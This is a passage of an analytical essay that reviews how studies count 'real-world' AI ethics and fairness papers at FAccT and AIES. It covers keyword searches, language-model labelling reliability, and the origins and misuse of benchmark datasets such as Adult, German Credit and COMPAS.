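The choice of which parts to read probably inflates the number of papers labeled concrete. Authors usually explain their motivation in the introduction, so a paper on classification may mention a hiring scandal or a wrongful arrest there, even if a later section shows that it used simulated data. The opposite error can occur when a paper opens with general principles and reports fieldwork in the middle, but this is probably rarer because authors have good reason to mention a real case early.

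Researchers can name an affected group without engaging with it. In *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026), three graduate students recall a university course assignment to predict insurance risk from medical records. They had to delete people whose data were unusual, then reflect on who those people were and how the model might fail them. They answered and carried on with the cleaned data. A paper written this way could well count as concrete, since it would have an application and might discuss an affected group, even though the discussion changed nothing in the method. The students were describing their own experience, so their account is evidence that this happens, but not of how often.

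For these reasons, 52% is close to an upper limit on the share of papers about deployed systems. Researchers who study a system in use almost always say what it is for, so the 272 papers should include nearly all such work. The count may miss a few, such as a study that only puts trolley problems to a chatbot. But the survey doesn't measure how many of the 272 concern a deployed system. Its figures are consistent with half of them doing so, which would be 26% of all papers, or with a tenth, which would be about 5%.

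Laufer and colleagues separately coded FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021. They classed about a third as using qualitative empirical methods, such as interviews, and 19% as using quantitative ones, such as randomised experiments. Only 23 of the 224 items they coded, or about 10%, used an original empirical dataset. The survey classed 58% of papers at the same conference as concrete, so many of those papers must have used no original dataset.

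However, collecting an original dataset is different from studying a deployed system. Researchers can collect new data from volunteers in a laboratory, and they can study a system in use through interviews or public records. Laufer and colleagues say they did not try to describe deployments in practice. Neither team set out to count papers on deployed systems, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give a sound estimate of that number.

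The abstract category is just as mixed. It can include a proof about error rates, an essay on universal moral principles and a thought experiment about superintelligence. Since AIES began with a broad agenda that included human-level AI, its rise in concrete papers may partly reflect fewer speculative submissions. The conference would then have changed, but not necessarily by publishing more fieldwork.

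### The papers called inadequate

Birhane and colleagues discuss two of the "inadequate" papers at some length. One was a collaboration with a public agency, so it is a useful test of whether contact with the real world is enough to make a paper adequate.

Some people in Los Angeles go through the courts repeatedly for minor offences. When they return, officials may not consider their earlier cases, because caseloads are heavy and records are poorly linked. The City Attorney's office created a unit to reduce reoffending, partly by diverting people to social services. In *Case Study*, Rodolfa, Salomon and colleagues (2020) describe a model they built with this unit. It ranks people by how likely they are to return to the system, so that staff can prepare help for the top 150. In tests, about 70% of the people on such a list did return.

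The purpose of the list affects what fairness requires. In criminal justice the worse error is often to flag someone wrongly, but when a list leads to help, leaving out someone who needs it may be worse. The model under-represented Hispanic people, and Rodolfa and colleagues worked out a correction. They also discussed the weaknesses of arrest data, the over-policing of some communities and the stigma the programme might attach to people.

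Birhane and colleagues acknowledge the researchers' good intentions and what they call "a healthy discussion on equity in the predictive models". They object that the researchers gave very little thought to the encounter between the institution and the person under arrest, especially from that person's point of view. In their view, the paper treats bias too narrowly and neglects the systems of race, class and gender that shape who gets arrested. They conclude that a predictive model added to an unjust institution "risks becoming anti-Black".

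The first part of this objection is well founded, because the consultation Rodolfa and colleagues describe was with officials. Someone with a string of minor arrests might not see an offer from the prosecutor's office as help, particularly if refusing it could count against them. The researchers could have learned this only by asking such people, not by using a better fairness metric.

The conclusion about anti-Blackness goes further than the evidence. The office was still implementing the model internally and exploring how to deploy it, so nobody could yet observe its effects. Without the model, the same people would still have come before the same prosecutor's office, but its staff would have known less about them and had no services ready. Finding out whether the project did harm would require following the people on the list and comparing them with similar people who were not on it.

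The project passes the naming test, nearly passes the deployment test and fails the stakeholder test. So a paper can focus on a particular agency, use real records and have a practical purpose, and still omit the people its critics consider most important.

The other case is Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018), in *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, who used a mathematical model and no data from any college. It works as follows:

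1. Each student belongs to one of two groups and has a level of qualification that nobody can observe directly. The groups differ in the average or the spread of this level.
2. An entrance exam measures the level with some random error. The college admits students above a cut-off, which it may set separately for each group.
3. Admitted students receive a grade, which also measures the level with random error.
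4. An employer who knows all of this estimates each graduate's level from the grade and the group, and hires the graduate if the estimate exceeds the cost of hiring.

The college might want equally qualified students to have the same chance of getting through both stages, regardless of group. It might also want to give the employer no reason to consider a student's group. Admitting everyone by the same cut-off achieves neither goal.

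As a simplified example, suppose the average level is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, and the levels and the grading error each have a variance of 1. Ignoring what the employer could infer from admission itself, the best estimate of a student's level is halfway between the group's average and the student's grade. If hiring costs 1.25, a student needs a grade above 1.5 to be hired from the first group and above 2.5 from the second.

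Kannan and colleagues prove that the college can achieve both aims if it reports no grades and sets a high enough cut-off for everyone. If it reports grades and employers differ in their hiring costs, no rule under which a better exam score never hurts an applicant can achieve either aim. The only exception is admitting nobody, which trivially gives everyone the same chance.

Birhane and colleagues quote the paper's stated limitation that it does not try to correct the historical forces behind the differences between groups. They call this a "historyless" exploration that assumes past inequity is irrelevant, and they expect people to use such work to support racist systems.

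That is not quite what Kannan and colleagues assumed. They begin by giving unequal access to schooling as a reason the groups differ, describe their goal as preventing inequity from spreading further, and say one might reasonably prefer a goal that makes up for the past. They also warn that real exam scores may be biased, although their model treats them as unbiased. Their result about a common cut-off is, if anything, an argument against ignoring group membership in admissions. The worry about misuse is more reasonable, because a politician could cite the impossibility proof against affirmative action and leave out the limitations.

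This paper also shows a gap in the concreteness measure. It concerns a real, disputed policy, which suggests "concrete", but it approaches fairness mainly through mathematics, which suggests "abstract". Birhane and colleagues do not report which label they gave it.

The two cases also make the disparity measure harder to interpret. Four of its values record how much attention a paper gives to unequal harm, but "inadequate" rates the quality of that attention. The Los Angeles paper would probably have been rated medium or strong if only the amount counted. Few papers received the label, so it hardly affects the totals, but it means the readers were partly agreeing on a moral and political judgement.

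### How later researchers have used the survey

The survey seems to have drawn no published rebuttal. St. Johns, in *Against Relationality*, responds to Birhane's earlier article on relational ethics, from 2021, not to the survey.

Most later authors have taken the results as given. Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption*, repeat the conclusion that papers gave only shallow consideration to marginalised groups. They use it to support their own argument that researchers from different disciplines fail to connect their concepts, but do not re-examine the labels. Unlike the survey, they add the qualification that specialists should be expected to concentrate on different topics, and that the trouble starts when they ignore one another's work.

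Raman and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that AI ethics researchers neglect harms to minority communities, and the disparity counts support this claim. They also cite it as evidence that the field disproportionately dismisses the work of researchers from those communities. The counts cannot support this second claim, because the labels describe what papers contain, not who wrote them or how other researchers received them.

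The 2022 paper's own distinction between grounded and ungrounded abstraction might have served the survey better than a choice between concrete and abstract. It defines an abstraction as ungrounded if it removes details that matter for its stated purpose, or if it creates risks for particular people where it is used. Labellers would then have to identify each paper's purpose. They could label a proof about admissions grounded if its authors claimed no more than they had proved, and could still label a paper ungrounded when it is full of references to real courts. Labellers would probably agree less often, since purposes are harder to identify than applications.

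Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use the survey to support a different point, that FAccT and AIES can represent AI ethics as a whole. They counted 1,775 papers from the two conferences up to July 2025. The survey's 526 papers are less than a third of that number, and all appeared before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022.

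## Literature counts since 2025 and what they measure

No team appears to have repeated the 2022 survey on later FAccT and AIES papers, but at least seven teams have published related counts since 2025. Each used its own set of papers and its own definition of contact with the real world. Some teams read the papers, some searched for keywords, and some had language models label them. Their headline figures range from 4% to 78%, mainly because they measured different things.

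### Newer counts of the two conferences

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how FAccT and AIES papers deal with trustworthiness, meaning whether an AI system deserves people's trust. They searched for the word "trustworthiness" in the full text of the proceedings from 2018 to 2025, except AIES 2025, which was not yet available. The search found 241 papers, 158 from FAccT and 83 from AIES. They removed six extended abstracts, screened the rest, and kept 43 that added to the understanding of a system's trustworthiness, excluding papers that only called for trustworthy AI.

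The 43 papers do fairly well on the naming test, since 22 dealt with high-stakes fields such as healthcare, finance, hiring and law, while 12 discussed AI in general. But Mehrotra and colleagues found neither verification nor validation in 34 of them. They use "verification" for evidence that a system has the properties it should have, and "validation" for such evidence under real conditions of use. The other nine papers relied mostly on surveys and user studies, including an experiment that tracked how 300 people's trust in an AI assistant grew, broke down and recovered as they used it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe all nine as work in controlled settings, so probably none of the 43 validated a system in their sense.

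Some of these papers did examine deployed systems. One was about algorithmic tools used in criminal justice, and another was about China's Social Credit System (probably the paper the 2022 team could not place in its categories). Researchers can study a system in use without testing whether it deserves trust.

The review also compares the values that designers intend a system to serve with the values it realises in practice. Transparency was an intended value in 26 papers, fairness in 19 and accountability in 12. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that intended and realised values differ significantly. One of their two examples is that explaining a system's decisions may not reduce the need to monitor it. The conclusion is plausible, but the review gives no matching count of realised values, so it doesn't measure how often the two differ.

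The selection of papers is the weakest point, because the search favours papers about the concept of trustworthiness itself. An audit that finds a hiring tool rejects qualified women helps people judge whether to trust the tool, but it may never use the word "trustworthiness". The labels are also less settled than the final agreement figure suggests. Three researchers independently coded a quarter of the papers and reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.62, which rose to 0.91 after about two months of discussion and recoding.

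Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh avoided the selection problem by taking all the papers they could find from the two conferences, 942 from FAccT and 833 from AIES. They compared these with 1,780 AI safety papers, mostly technical work on making AI systems robust, understandable and controllable. One of the two authors read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories from a list of risks and remedies.

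Methods that involve affected people appeared almost only in the ethics papers, as did work on recourse, meaning a person's ability to challenge an automated decision or get it changed. Both the ethics and the safety papers contained mathematics, but ethics researchers studied the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, while safety researchers more often studied the formal properties of AI agents.

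This comparison shows only that participation is more common in ethics research than in safety research. The finding would be the same if ethics researchers involved affected people in just 2% of their papers and safety researchers in almost none. The categories also describe problems and remedies rather than evidence, so a paper on bias in facial recognition could get the same labels whether its authors tested a product that the police use or trained their own model. Nobody independently checked this part of the labelling.

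The newest count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including AIES 2025. Most came from large machine learning conferences, but 835 were from FAccT and 767 from AIES. By this count, 78% of ethics papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 11% of safety papers, and 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics.

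The gap between 78% and 11% is partly a result of the definitions. The models were instructed to label a paper "AI ethics" if, judging by its title and abstract, it mainly concerned harms that AI systems cause to people and groups. Abstracts that mention such harms were therefore more likely to get that label, so most ethics papers would be expected to mention harm.

Silva and Oduro also looked at the kinds of evidence researchers use, and are unusual in naming evidence from participants, deployments and audits. They stated in advance that their argument would fail if safety researchers used such evidence about as often as ethics researchers did, and they conclude that the rates differ. A comparison between two fields cannot establish that evidence from deployed systems is common in either.

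Silva and Oduro's result on race is less circular. They found 254 papers that focus on race, 55% of which appeared at FAccT, AIES and a smaller ethics conference called EAAMO. Papers focused on race made up about 8% of the papers at those three conferences and about 0.2% at the other seven. Silva and Oduro caution that a paper can name anti-Black harm without addressing it well.

No similar count appears to cover the 2026 conferences yet, although FAccT has sorted its own accepted papers by main focus.

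### Keyword lists and topic labels

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined research on generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author from five leading AI companies or six American universities, and used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk settings and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and false statements by chatbots. They report that only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones covered any of these topics.

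Those percentages are of all the generative AI papers, not of the 1,178 on safety. The total includes papers on topics such as making a model run faster, where nobody would expect a discussion of hospitals or persuasion.

The percentages also depend on fractional authorship, in which Strauss and colleagues credit each institution with its share of a paper's authors. A paper with two authors at Stanford, three at Google and five at a hospital outside the sample adds 0.2 to the academic total and 0.3 to the corporate total, and the hospital's share is not counted. This method gives totals of 3,578 academic papers and 1,527 corporate ones. The keyword search found the equivalent of 217 academic papers and 67 corporate ones, or 6% and 4%.

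Fractional counting stops a paper with dozens of authors from counting in full for every institution involved, but it can make research with outside partners look rarer than it is. Suppose a university produces 100 papers, 90 written by its own staff and 10 written half by its staff and half by a hospital's. The joint papers are 10% of the total but only about 5% of the university's fractional count (5 out of 95). People who study systems in use probably write with hospitals, banks or public agencies more often than other researchers do, in which case the method understates their share.

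The word lists are probably a bigger problem, because they are short.

| Area | Words in the search | Examples of words not in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | hospital, health insurance, clinician | patient, doctor, diagnosis |
| Finance | finance, financial | loan, credit score, bank |
| Commercial | advertisement, marketing, hiring, recruiting | résumé, job applicant |
| Misinformation | misinformation, disinformation, spam, phishing | fake news, propaganda |

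An abstract reporting that a chatbot gives patients dangerous advice about their medicines might contain none of the search terms. The search could also miss an abstract about a language model that ranks job applicants by their résumés. There are no lists for courts, policing, schools or welfare offices.

A paper can match without examining a system in use. A benchmark of financial exam questions would match, as would a laboratory study of "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a flaw in how it is scored during training. The largest corporate category, with 24 papers, covers factual and coding errors, which researchers can study without looking at any particular setting. The medical, finance and commercial lists together account for at most 1.5% of corporate papers and 2.9% of academic ones.

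Strauss and colleagues came closer to measuring whether papers study deployed systems. They used two language models to estimate what share of the papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with problems after deployment. The estimates ranged from around 15 to 35%, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion. One of the models had also generated the working definition, which included usage data, live monitoring and user studies, and both models left many papers unclassified. Strauss and colleagues attribute the shortage of such papers partly to commercial incentives, since companies hold the usage data and have reasons not to publish what it reveals.

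Sorting papers by topic has a similar weakness. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) sorted 692 papers on AI bias by hand into five themes. All were published since 2015 except one influential paper from 2012. General fairness was the largest theme, with 319 papers (46.1%), followed by language models (21.8%), health (16.6%), recommender systems (10.0%) and methods for data structured as networks (5.5%).

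The share of bias research with no application could be higher or lower than 46.1%. It could be lower because there was no theme for hiring, lending or criminal justice, so a study of the COMPAS risk score could easily end up under general fairness with a theorem about error rates. It could be higher because two of the other themes describe techniques, not uses, and a paper on language models may consist entirely of tests on invented sentences.

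Shrestha and colleagues checked their themes by having software group the abstracts by similarity of meaning, without seeing the theme labels. The software produced four groups. Most health papers fell into one and most recommender papers into another, which suggests that those two themes are real. The general fairness papers were more spread out, with about 81% in one group and most of the rest across the other three.

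Shrestha and colleagues were mainly interested in who writes this research. The first author worked in the United States for 48.7% of all the papers and 58.3% of those on general fairness. They worry that researchers elsewhere adopt definitions and methods that reflect American conditions, although they acknowledge that their data do not show that the methods work worse abroad. They also searched mainly English-language databases, which probably exaggerates the imbalance. Where an author works is also weak evidence of contact with deployed systems, because researchers in any country may study a Dutch welfare algorithm or run experiments on American census records.

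### Proposals, trials and advice for practice

*Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) comes closest among the newer counts to measuring deployment, but it covers only AI agents for social good. It surveys 112 papers that propose agents for work such as disaster response, public health and government. An agent here is a system that pursues a goal by planning, monitoring, using tools or coordinating with others. The authors searched for papers related to the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending poverty to building just institutions.

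The authors found that 46 papers were purely conceptual and 33 used only simulations. Another 23 reported small-scale tests, and 5 reported deployment in the field. Most of the few remaining papers had a mixed status. Their headline figure of 25% for any real-world test combines the small-scale tests with the field deployments.

The guidelines required a field deployment to involve real users in the setting where they would normally use the system. A small-scale test could be a study in which recruited participants try a prototype, which would not count as studying a deployed system. The better figure for studies of deployed systems is therefore 5 of 112, or 4.5%.

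Eighty-two papers, or 73%, did not say in the title or abstract where the agent would be used, 16 claimed a broad or global scope, and only 14 named a particular country, city, region or population. None of the 47 papers on institutions and social policy named a particular place, compared with 6 of 38 on health and welfare. Nemkova and colleagues find this omission troubling because a system for courts or public administration depends heavily on local law.

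The zero is partly due to how they grouped the papers. They put a paper with several goals in the group for its lowest-numbered goal, so a paper on both health (goal 3) and justice (goal 16) counted as a health paper. Of the 39 papers that dealt with goal 16 (justice and institutions) at all, one did name a particular place, though the overall pattern still holds.

The survey also allows a rough check on whether papers that pass something like the naming test are more likely to involve trials. Of the 28 papers that gave any geographic context, 8 (29%) reported a test or deployment, compared with 20 of the 80 (25%) that gave none. With so few papers, the true rate for those giving geographic context could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 percentage points lower to 23 points higher than for the rest. The survey therefore gives no reason to treat a named place as a sign of a trial, but it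 can't rule out a connection.

The selection rules excluded commercial systems without a clear social purpose, and the authors note that some relevant systems may appear only in government pilots or charities' reports. The 4.5% is a share of academic proposals, not of agents in use.

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, examined whether researchers explain how to use their results. They searched ten years of papers from FAccT and from conferences on language technology and machine learning, screened 727 abstracts by hand, and read 189 papers on bias in AI systems. Of the 189, 163 offered a new benchmark or a new method of reducing bias, but only 20 of the 189 (10.6%) said how to apply the findings in real systems or design processes.

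Ghosh and Wilson counted a paper only if it set out the conditions under which someone could use its method; publishing the code was not enough. One paper that qualified found gender bias in the image generator Stable Diffusion and gave recommendations to developers and users. This standard measures how useful a paper is to practitioners, not how much its authors learned from practice. The two can differ because a laboratory study may offer good advice and a careful product audit may offer none.

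The review also provides little evidence about FAccT, because only 19 FAccT papers reached the screening stage. Ghosh and Wilson excluded reviews of service providers, and they cite one such review as an example. That choice made sense for a survey of research on biased outputs, but it removed some of the work closest to industry.

### How well language models label papers

Reading thousands of papers takes people months, so researchers increasingly use language models to read and label them. A person can check a model's work by labeling some of the same papers without seeing its answers.

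Nemkova and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B label every candidate paper from its title and abstract. One author then independently labelled 50 of the papers. On deployment status, each model agreed with the author on 35 of the 50 (70%). For GPT-4o, random labelling in the same proportions would have produced about 21 matches. Kappa, which adjusts for this chance agreement, was 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for Llama.

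That is a poor result, but the test was deliberately hard. The 50 papers included all 18 on which the models had disagreed about relevance and 15 whose deployment status was in dispute. Agreement on the full set was probably better. The author's labels replaced the models' for all 50, which left 62 papers in the final survey labeled only by a model.

Mistakes in classifying those 62 papers probably make deployment look rarer than it is. The models were instructed to choose "conceptual" when an abstract gave too little information, and authors don't always mention a field trial in the abstract. If the models missed three field deployments, the true number would be eight instead of five.

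Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gave a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, the full text of nearly every paper. The model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far the paper combined the ideas of both. They conclude that 95.4% of papers did neither to any great extent. When they scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62.

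The lower figures are the better guide to reliability, because a person who has read an argument for an answer can no longer check it independently. After reading the model's argument, the authors may well have seen something they had missed, but they may also have abandoned a correct judgement.

The 272 papers consisted of all 172 that the model had initially assigned to the rarer categories and 100 chosen at random from the rest. This sample is good for finding papers wrongly included in the rarer categories but weak for finding papers wrongly left out. If the model had wrongly left out 2% of the roughly 3,400 papers it put in the large category, a sample of 100 would contain only about two of them, but there would be nearly 70 in total, enough to raise the final count from 163 to about 230.

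A better model may not solve the problem, because the questions are hard. Whether a paper "engages" with a field or "validates" a claim depends on how strictly the reader defines those words. GPT-6 Luna's answers agreed only moderately with the researchers' even though it read whole papers, and initial agreement among Mehrotra's three human coders was 0.62.

Moderate agreement distorts results most when researchers are counting something rare. Suppose 50 papers out of 1,000 examine a deployed system. A model correctly identifies 40 of them and wrongly adds 38 of the other 950. Its labels match a careful reader's on 95% of the papers, and kappa is 0.60, higher than in either team's first comparison. But researchers using those labels would report that 7.8% of papers examine a deployed system when the true figure is 5%, and almost half the papers they counted would not examine one.

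Researchers can correct for this if people label a random sample with enough papers in the rare category to reveal both kinds of error. They can also sample more papers from the difficult categories, as long as they adjust for it afterwards. Strauss and colleagues report no human check of their model's labels, and in different places they name three different OpenAI models as the one that did the sorting. This affects their division of papers into safety topics, but not the 4% and 6%, which come from the keyword search.

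### What each count treats as "real-world"

For each study, the table gives the result that comes closest to measuring whether papers study deployed systems and the people they affect. It also includes the 2022 survey for comparison.

| Study | Papers counted | What counts as "real-world" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | 526 from FAccT and AIES, 2018–2021 | An existing application, group or social setting | 52% |
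| Mehrotra and colleagues | 43 on trustworthiness from the same conferences, 2018–2025 | Any verification or validation, including in controlled settings | 21% |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 1,775 from the same conferences, 2018–2025 | No direct measure; labels cover risks and remedies | None |
| Silva and Oduro | Ethics and safety papers among 69,290, 2020–2025 | A mention of harms that affect society directly | 78% of ethics papers, 11% of safety papers |
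| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 on generative AI, 2020–2025 | A listed word in the title or abstract | 4% corporate, 6% academic |
| Shrestha and colleagues | 692 on AI bias, mostly 2015–2026 | A theme other than general fairness | 53.9% |
| Nemkova and colleagues | 112 on agents for social good, 2015–2026 | A small test or field deployment | 25%; field deployment alone 4.5% |
| Ghosh and Wilson | 189 on bias in AI systems, about ten years to January 2025 | Advice on applying the findings | 10.6% |

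The figures 52%, 21%, 10.6% and 4% are not a time series. The papers Mehrotra counted start in the same year as those in the 2022 survey, and the ones Ghosh and Wilson counted start earlier. The differences between the studies would make the percentages fall even if researchers had changed nothing about their work, so the figures don't show that researchers are turning away from real-world work.

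The same paper could also count as real-world in one study and not in another. If researchers at Stanford studied a chatbot agent that a county uses to answer questions about housing benefit, and found that it gave worse advice in Spanish, the 2022 team would call the paper concrete, and Nemkova and colleagues would call it a field deployment. Strauss and colleagues would miss it unless the abstract contained one of their keywords. Ghosh and Wilson would count it only if the researchers explained how to apply their findings, and Mehrotra and colleagues would find it only if it used the word "trustworthiness".

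Even the number of papers in a given year is uncertain. For 2021, the 2022 survey implies about 99 AIES papers and 81 FAccT papers, while Silva and Oduro count 109 and 74. Teams differ on whether to include short papers and abstracts, and that choice can change a percentage even when the research is the same.

To find a trend, a team would have to apply one definition to the same conferences every year and read the methods sections, where authors say what system they examined and whom they spoke to. If about 15% of papers examined a deployed system, a random sample of 200 papers from each year would give the share to within about five percentage points. In the early years, the conferences published few enough papers to read them all.

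## Benchmark datasets as a substitute for real systems

Researchers can publish a paper about fair lending without studying any lender. They might open with people whom banks wrongly refused credit, then download a public table in which each row describes a past borrower and one column, the label, records whether that person repaid. Much as in the hiring experiment on census records, they train a model on the table and report how far a new fairness method shrinks the gap between groups, but no bank has used the model.

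### Where the most popular datasets come from

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) documented 226 datasets that fairness researchers had used. The most popular were Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, the same three as at FAccT. Of these, only COMPAS contains the output of a deployed system.

| | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | US Current Population Survey, March 1994 | Loans from a regional bank in southern Germany, 1973–1975 | Risk scores from 2013–2014 and criminal records, Broward County, Florida |
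| What the label records | Income above $50,000 a year | Whether the borrower paid every instalment on time | Whether a jail booked the person for a new offence within two years |
| Link to a deployed system | None | Real lending, but no scores from a lending program | Scores that the COMPAS software gave to defendants |

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker prepared the Adult dataset to test machine learning programs and donated it to a public repository in 1996. It has 48,842 rows, with details such as age, sex, race and education. Fabris and colleagues call its prediction task contrived, since predicting people's incomes has little social use.

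The $50,000 threshold can also make a model more accurate for disadvantaged groups than for everyone, the reverse of what happens in many real applications. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retiring Adult* that the median US income in 1994 was $26,000. Only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women earned more than $50,000, so a program that answered "no" for every woman would be right about 89% of the time. A standard model trained on Adult was right for 92.7% of women and 91.4% of Black people, compared with 85% of everyone.

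Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the original survey records, which give exact incomes, and tried thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000 to see how much the choice mattered. Giving two groups the same rate of positive predictions reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. More than 300 fairness papers had used Adult by then, so many researchers had tested their methods at $50,000, a threshold that made the loss of accuracy from fairness look unusually small.

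The German Credit dataset comes from real lending, but everyone in it received a loan, so researchers cannot use it to study the applicants the bank refused. Its original documentation also contains serious mistakes. It reverses the code for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. Another code combines single men with women who were married, divorced or separated, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from it.

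A corrected version of German Credit appeared in 2019, but Fabris and colleagues found that researchers were still using the supposed sex column years later. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) found that 10 of 22 papers using the dataset reported extracting sex or gender from it. The groups in those papers were not men and women, so a small gap between them is not evidence of equal treatment by sex.

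### How often papers use them

Laufer and colleagues found that 69% of the 224 FAccT papers they coded dealt with fairness and that 75 of the 224 used a ready-made dataset. Adult appeared in 14 of those 75 papers, COMPAS in 13 and German Credit in 8. Together, the three datasets appeared in at most 35 papers, or 16% of the total. FAccT also publishes legal analysis, interviews and other work that doesn't need such data. But about three times as many papers used a ready-made dataset as an original one.

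Other teams reviewed papers that were more likely to use a dataset. Fabris and colleagues selected 558 articles with words such as "fair" or "bias" in the title from seven conferences, including FAccT and AIES, and from related workshops. Simson and colleagues limited their review to 142 papers on models that classify people using tables of data. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) covers 95 studies that treat fairness as a software engineering problem, from a search updated in September 2025.

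| Count | Papers | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | 75 FAccT papers with ready-made data, 2018–2021 | 14 (19%) | 13 (17%) | 8 (11%) |
| Fabris and colleagues | 558 fairness articles, 2014–2021 | 118 (21%) | 81 (15%) | 35 (6%) |
| Simson and colleagues | 142 papers on fair classification, up to 2021 | 84 (59%) | 69 (49%) | 26 (18%) |
| Nepomuceno and Petrillo | 95 software fairness studies, up to 2025 | 48 (51%) | 30 (32%) | 37 (39%) |

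The higher percentages show that researchers who run experiments on tabular data choose from a very short list of datasets. They come from samples with more of these experiments, so they aren't evidence that use of the datasets is growing. This reliance on a few datasets seems to have changed little in software engineering. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 164 papers, had already found that most tasks used structured data such as Adult, and that researchers barely studied images, sound or text.

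Nepomuceno and Petrillo also looked for signs that industry could use the research. In 82 of the 95 studies, all the authors worked at universities or research centres, and the other 13 had authors from both academia and companies. On a nine-point scale of technological readiness, Nepomuceno and Petrillo placed 50 studies at levels 3 to 5, which cover proofs of concept and early validation, and only 11 at levels 8 or 9. Seven studies dealt with deployment and nine with maintenance.

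An author's employer is weak evidence of whether a paper studies a deployed system. Academics can audit a company's product without a co-author from the company, and company researchers can work on benchmark datasets such as Adult. The small number of studies on deployment and maintenance is more informative, but the search found only papers that mention both "software" and "fairness", so it is weak evidence about research published at FAccT.

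No similar count appears to exist for fairness papers on language models, which usually need text instead of tables. Fabris and colleagues list several text datasets made for fairness research, including Winogender and WinoBias, which test for gender bias in how software works out whom a pronoun refers to. None of these was among the nine most used datasets in their survey, but the survey ended in June 2021, and the seven conferences it covered did not include the main ones on language technology.

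### COMPAS, from investigation to benchmark

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County. Its journalists obtained the scores from the sheriff's office, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who had returned to jail within two years.

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 48% of white people and 28% of Black people as low risk. Researchers still rely on ProPublica's work. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) repeats these error rates, then demonstrates a new method on the same data.

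Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white defendants. Both sides' figures could be right, since the incompatibility results show that a score cannot be equal on every measure when the groups' recorded arrest rates differ. Northpointe also objected, as Fabris and colleagues report, that ProPublica's data lacked several of the risk factors that COMPAS uses. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to rebuild COMPAS from the data than for the investigation, because one can compare scores with later arrests without knowing how the software calculated the scores.

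After ProPublica published its dataset, many other researchers used it to train new models that predict arrests from columns such as age, race and criminal history, rather than to test the scores that courts had received. *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020), for example, treats the recorded arrests as the truth about reoffending and learns new prediction rules from the table. Even if those rules are fair, their fairness is not evidence about how COMPAS treats defendants in Broward County.

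The two uses can produce very different numbers. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), Cooper combined many models trained on the COMPAS data and found that false positive rates differed between groups by only 1.8 to 3 percentage points, while ProPublica found a gap of 22 points. Cooper tested new models and ProPublica tested a product in use, so the results don't conflict. But a reader who sees "COMPAS" in both could easily conclude that Cooper had found the product nearly fair.

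Birhane and colleagues looked closely at how FAccT and AIES papers used ProPublica's study, one of the works those papers cited most often. Many papers mentioned the study or its data only briefly, then tried to make predictions of reoffending fairer. Most did not discuss how ProPublica had assembled the data or how stereotypes might have shaped them. They also rarely discussed what "reoffending" means in a society that treats some groups as more likely to be criminals, or whether better algorithms would harm marginalised people overall. Their focus on improving predictions left out questions such as how to help people return to society after prison.

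Birhane and colleagues criticise a paper by Taskesen and colleagues that proposes a statistical test of whether a classifier is fair and demonstrates it on the COMPAS data. They commend the paper for using real data but object that it ignores the history and institutions behind the data. This objection is much stronger against a paper that draws conclusions about courts than against one that only shows how to calculate a test.

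Birhane and colleagues think two other papers did better. Fogliato and colleagues investigated racial bias in arrest data, questioned what arrest records measure, and discussed how police respond to crime in segregated, mostly Black areas. Krafft and colleagues worked with community organisers and people who had experienced marginalisation to design a toolkit for auditing AI. Neither paper offers a better dataset for testing new methods. Birhane and colleagues do not say how many of the COMPAS papers fell short, so their reading is evidence that the habit is common, but it does not show exactly how common.

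### Errors in the COMPAS data

In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that risk assessment datasets are unsuitable as general benchmarks, even for researchers who care only about the technical result. Their team included practitioners and researchers from several disciplines. The main problem they identify, which Chouldechova raised about court records, is that the label shows arrests rather than offences.

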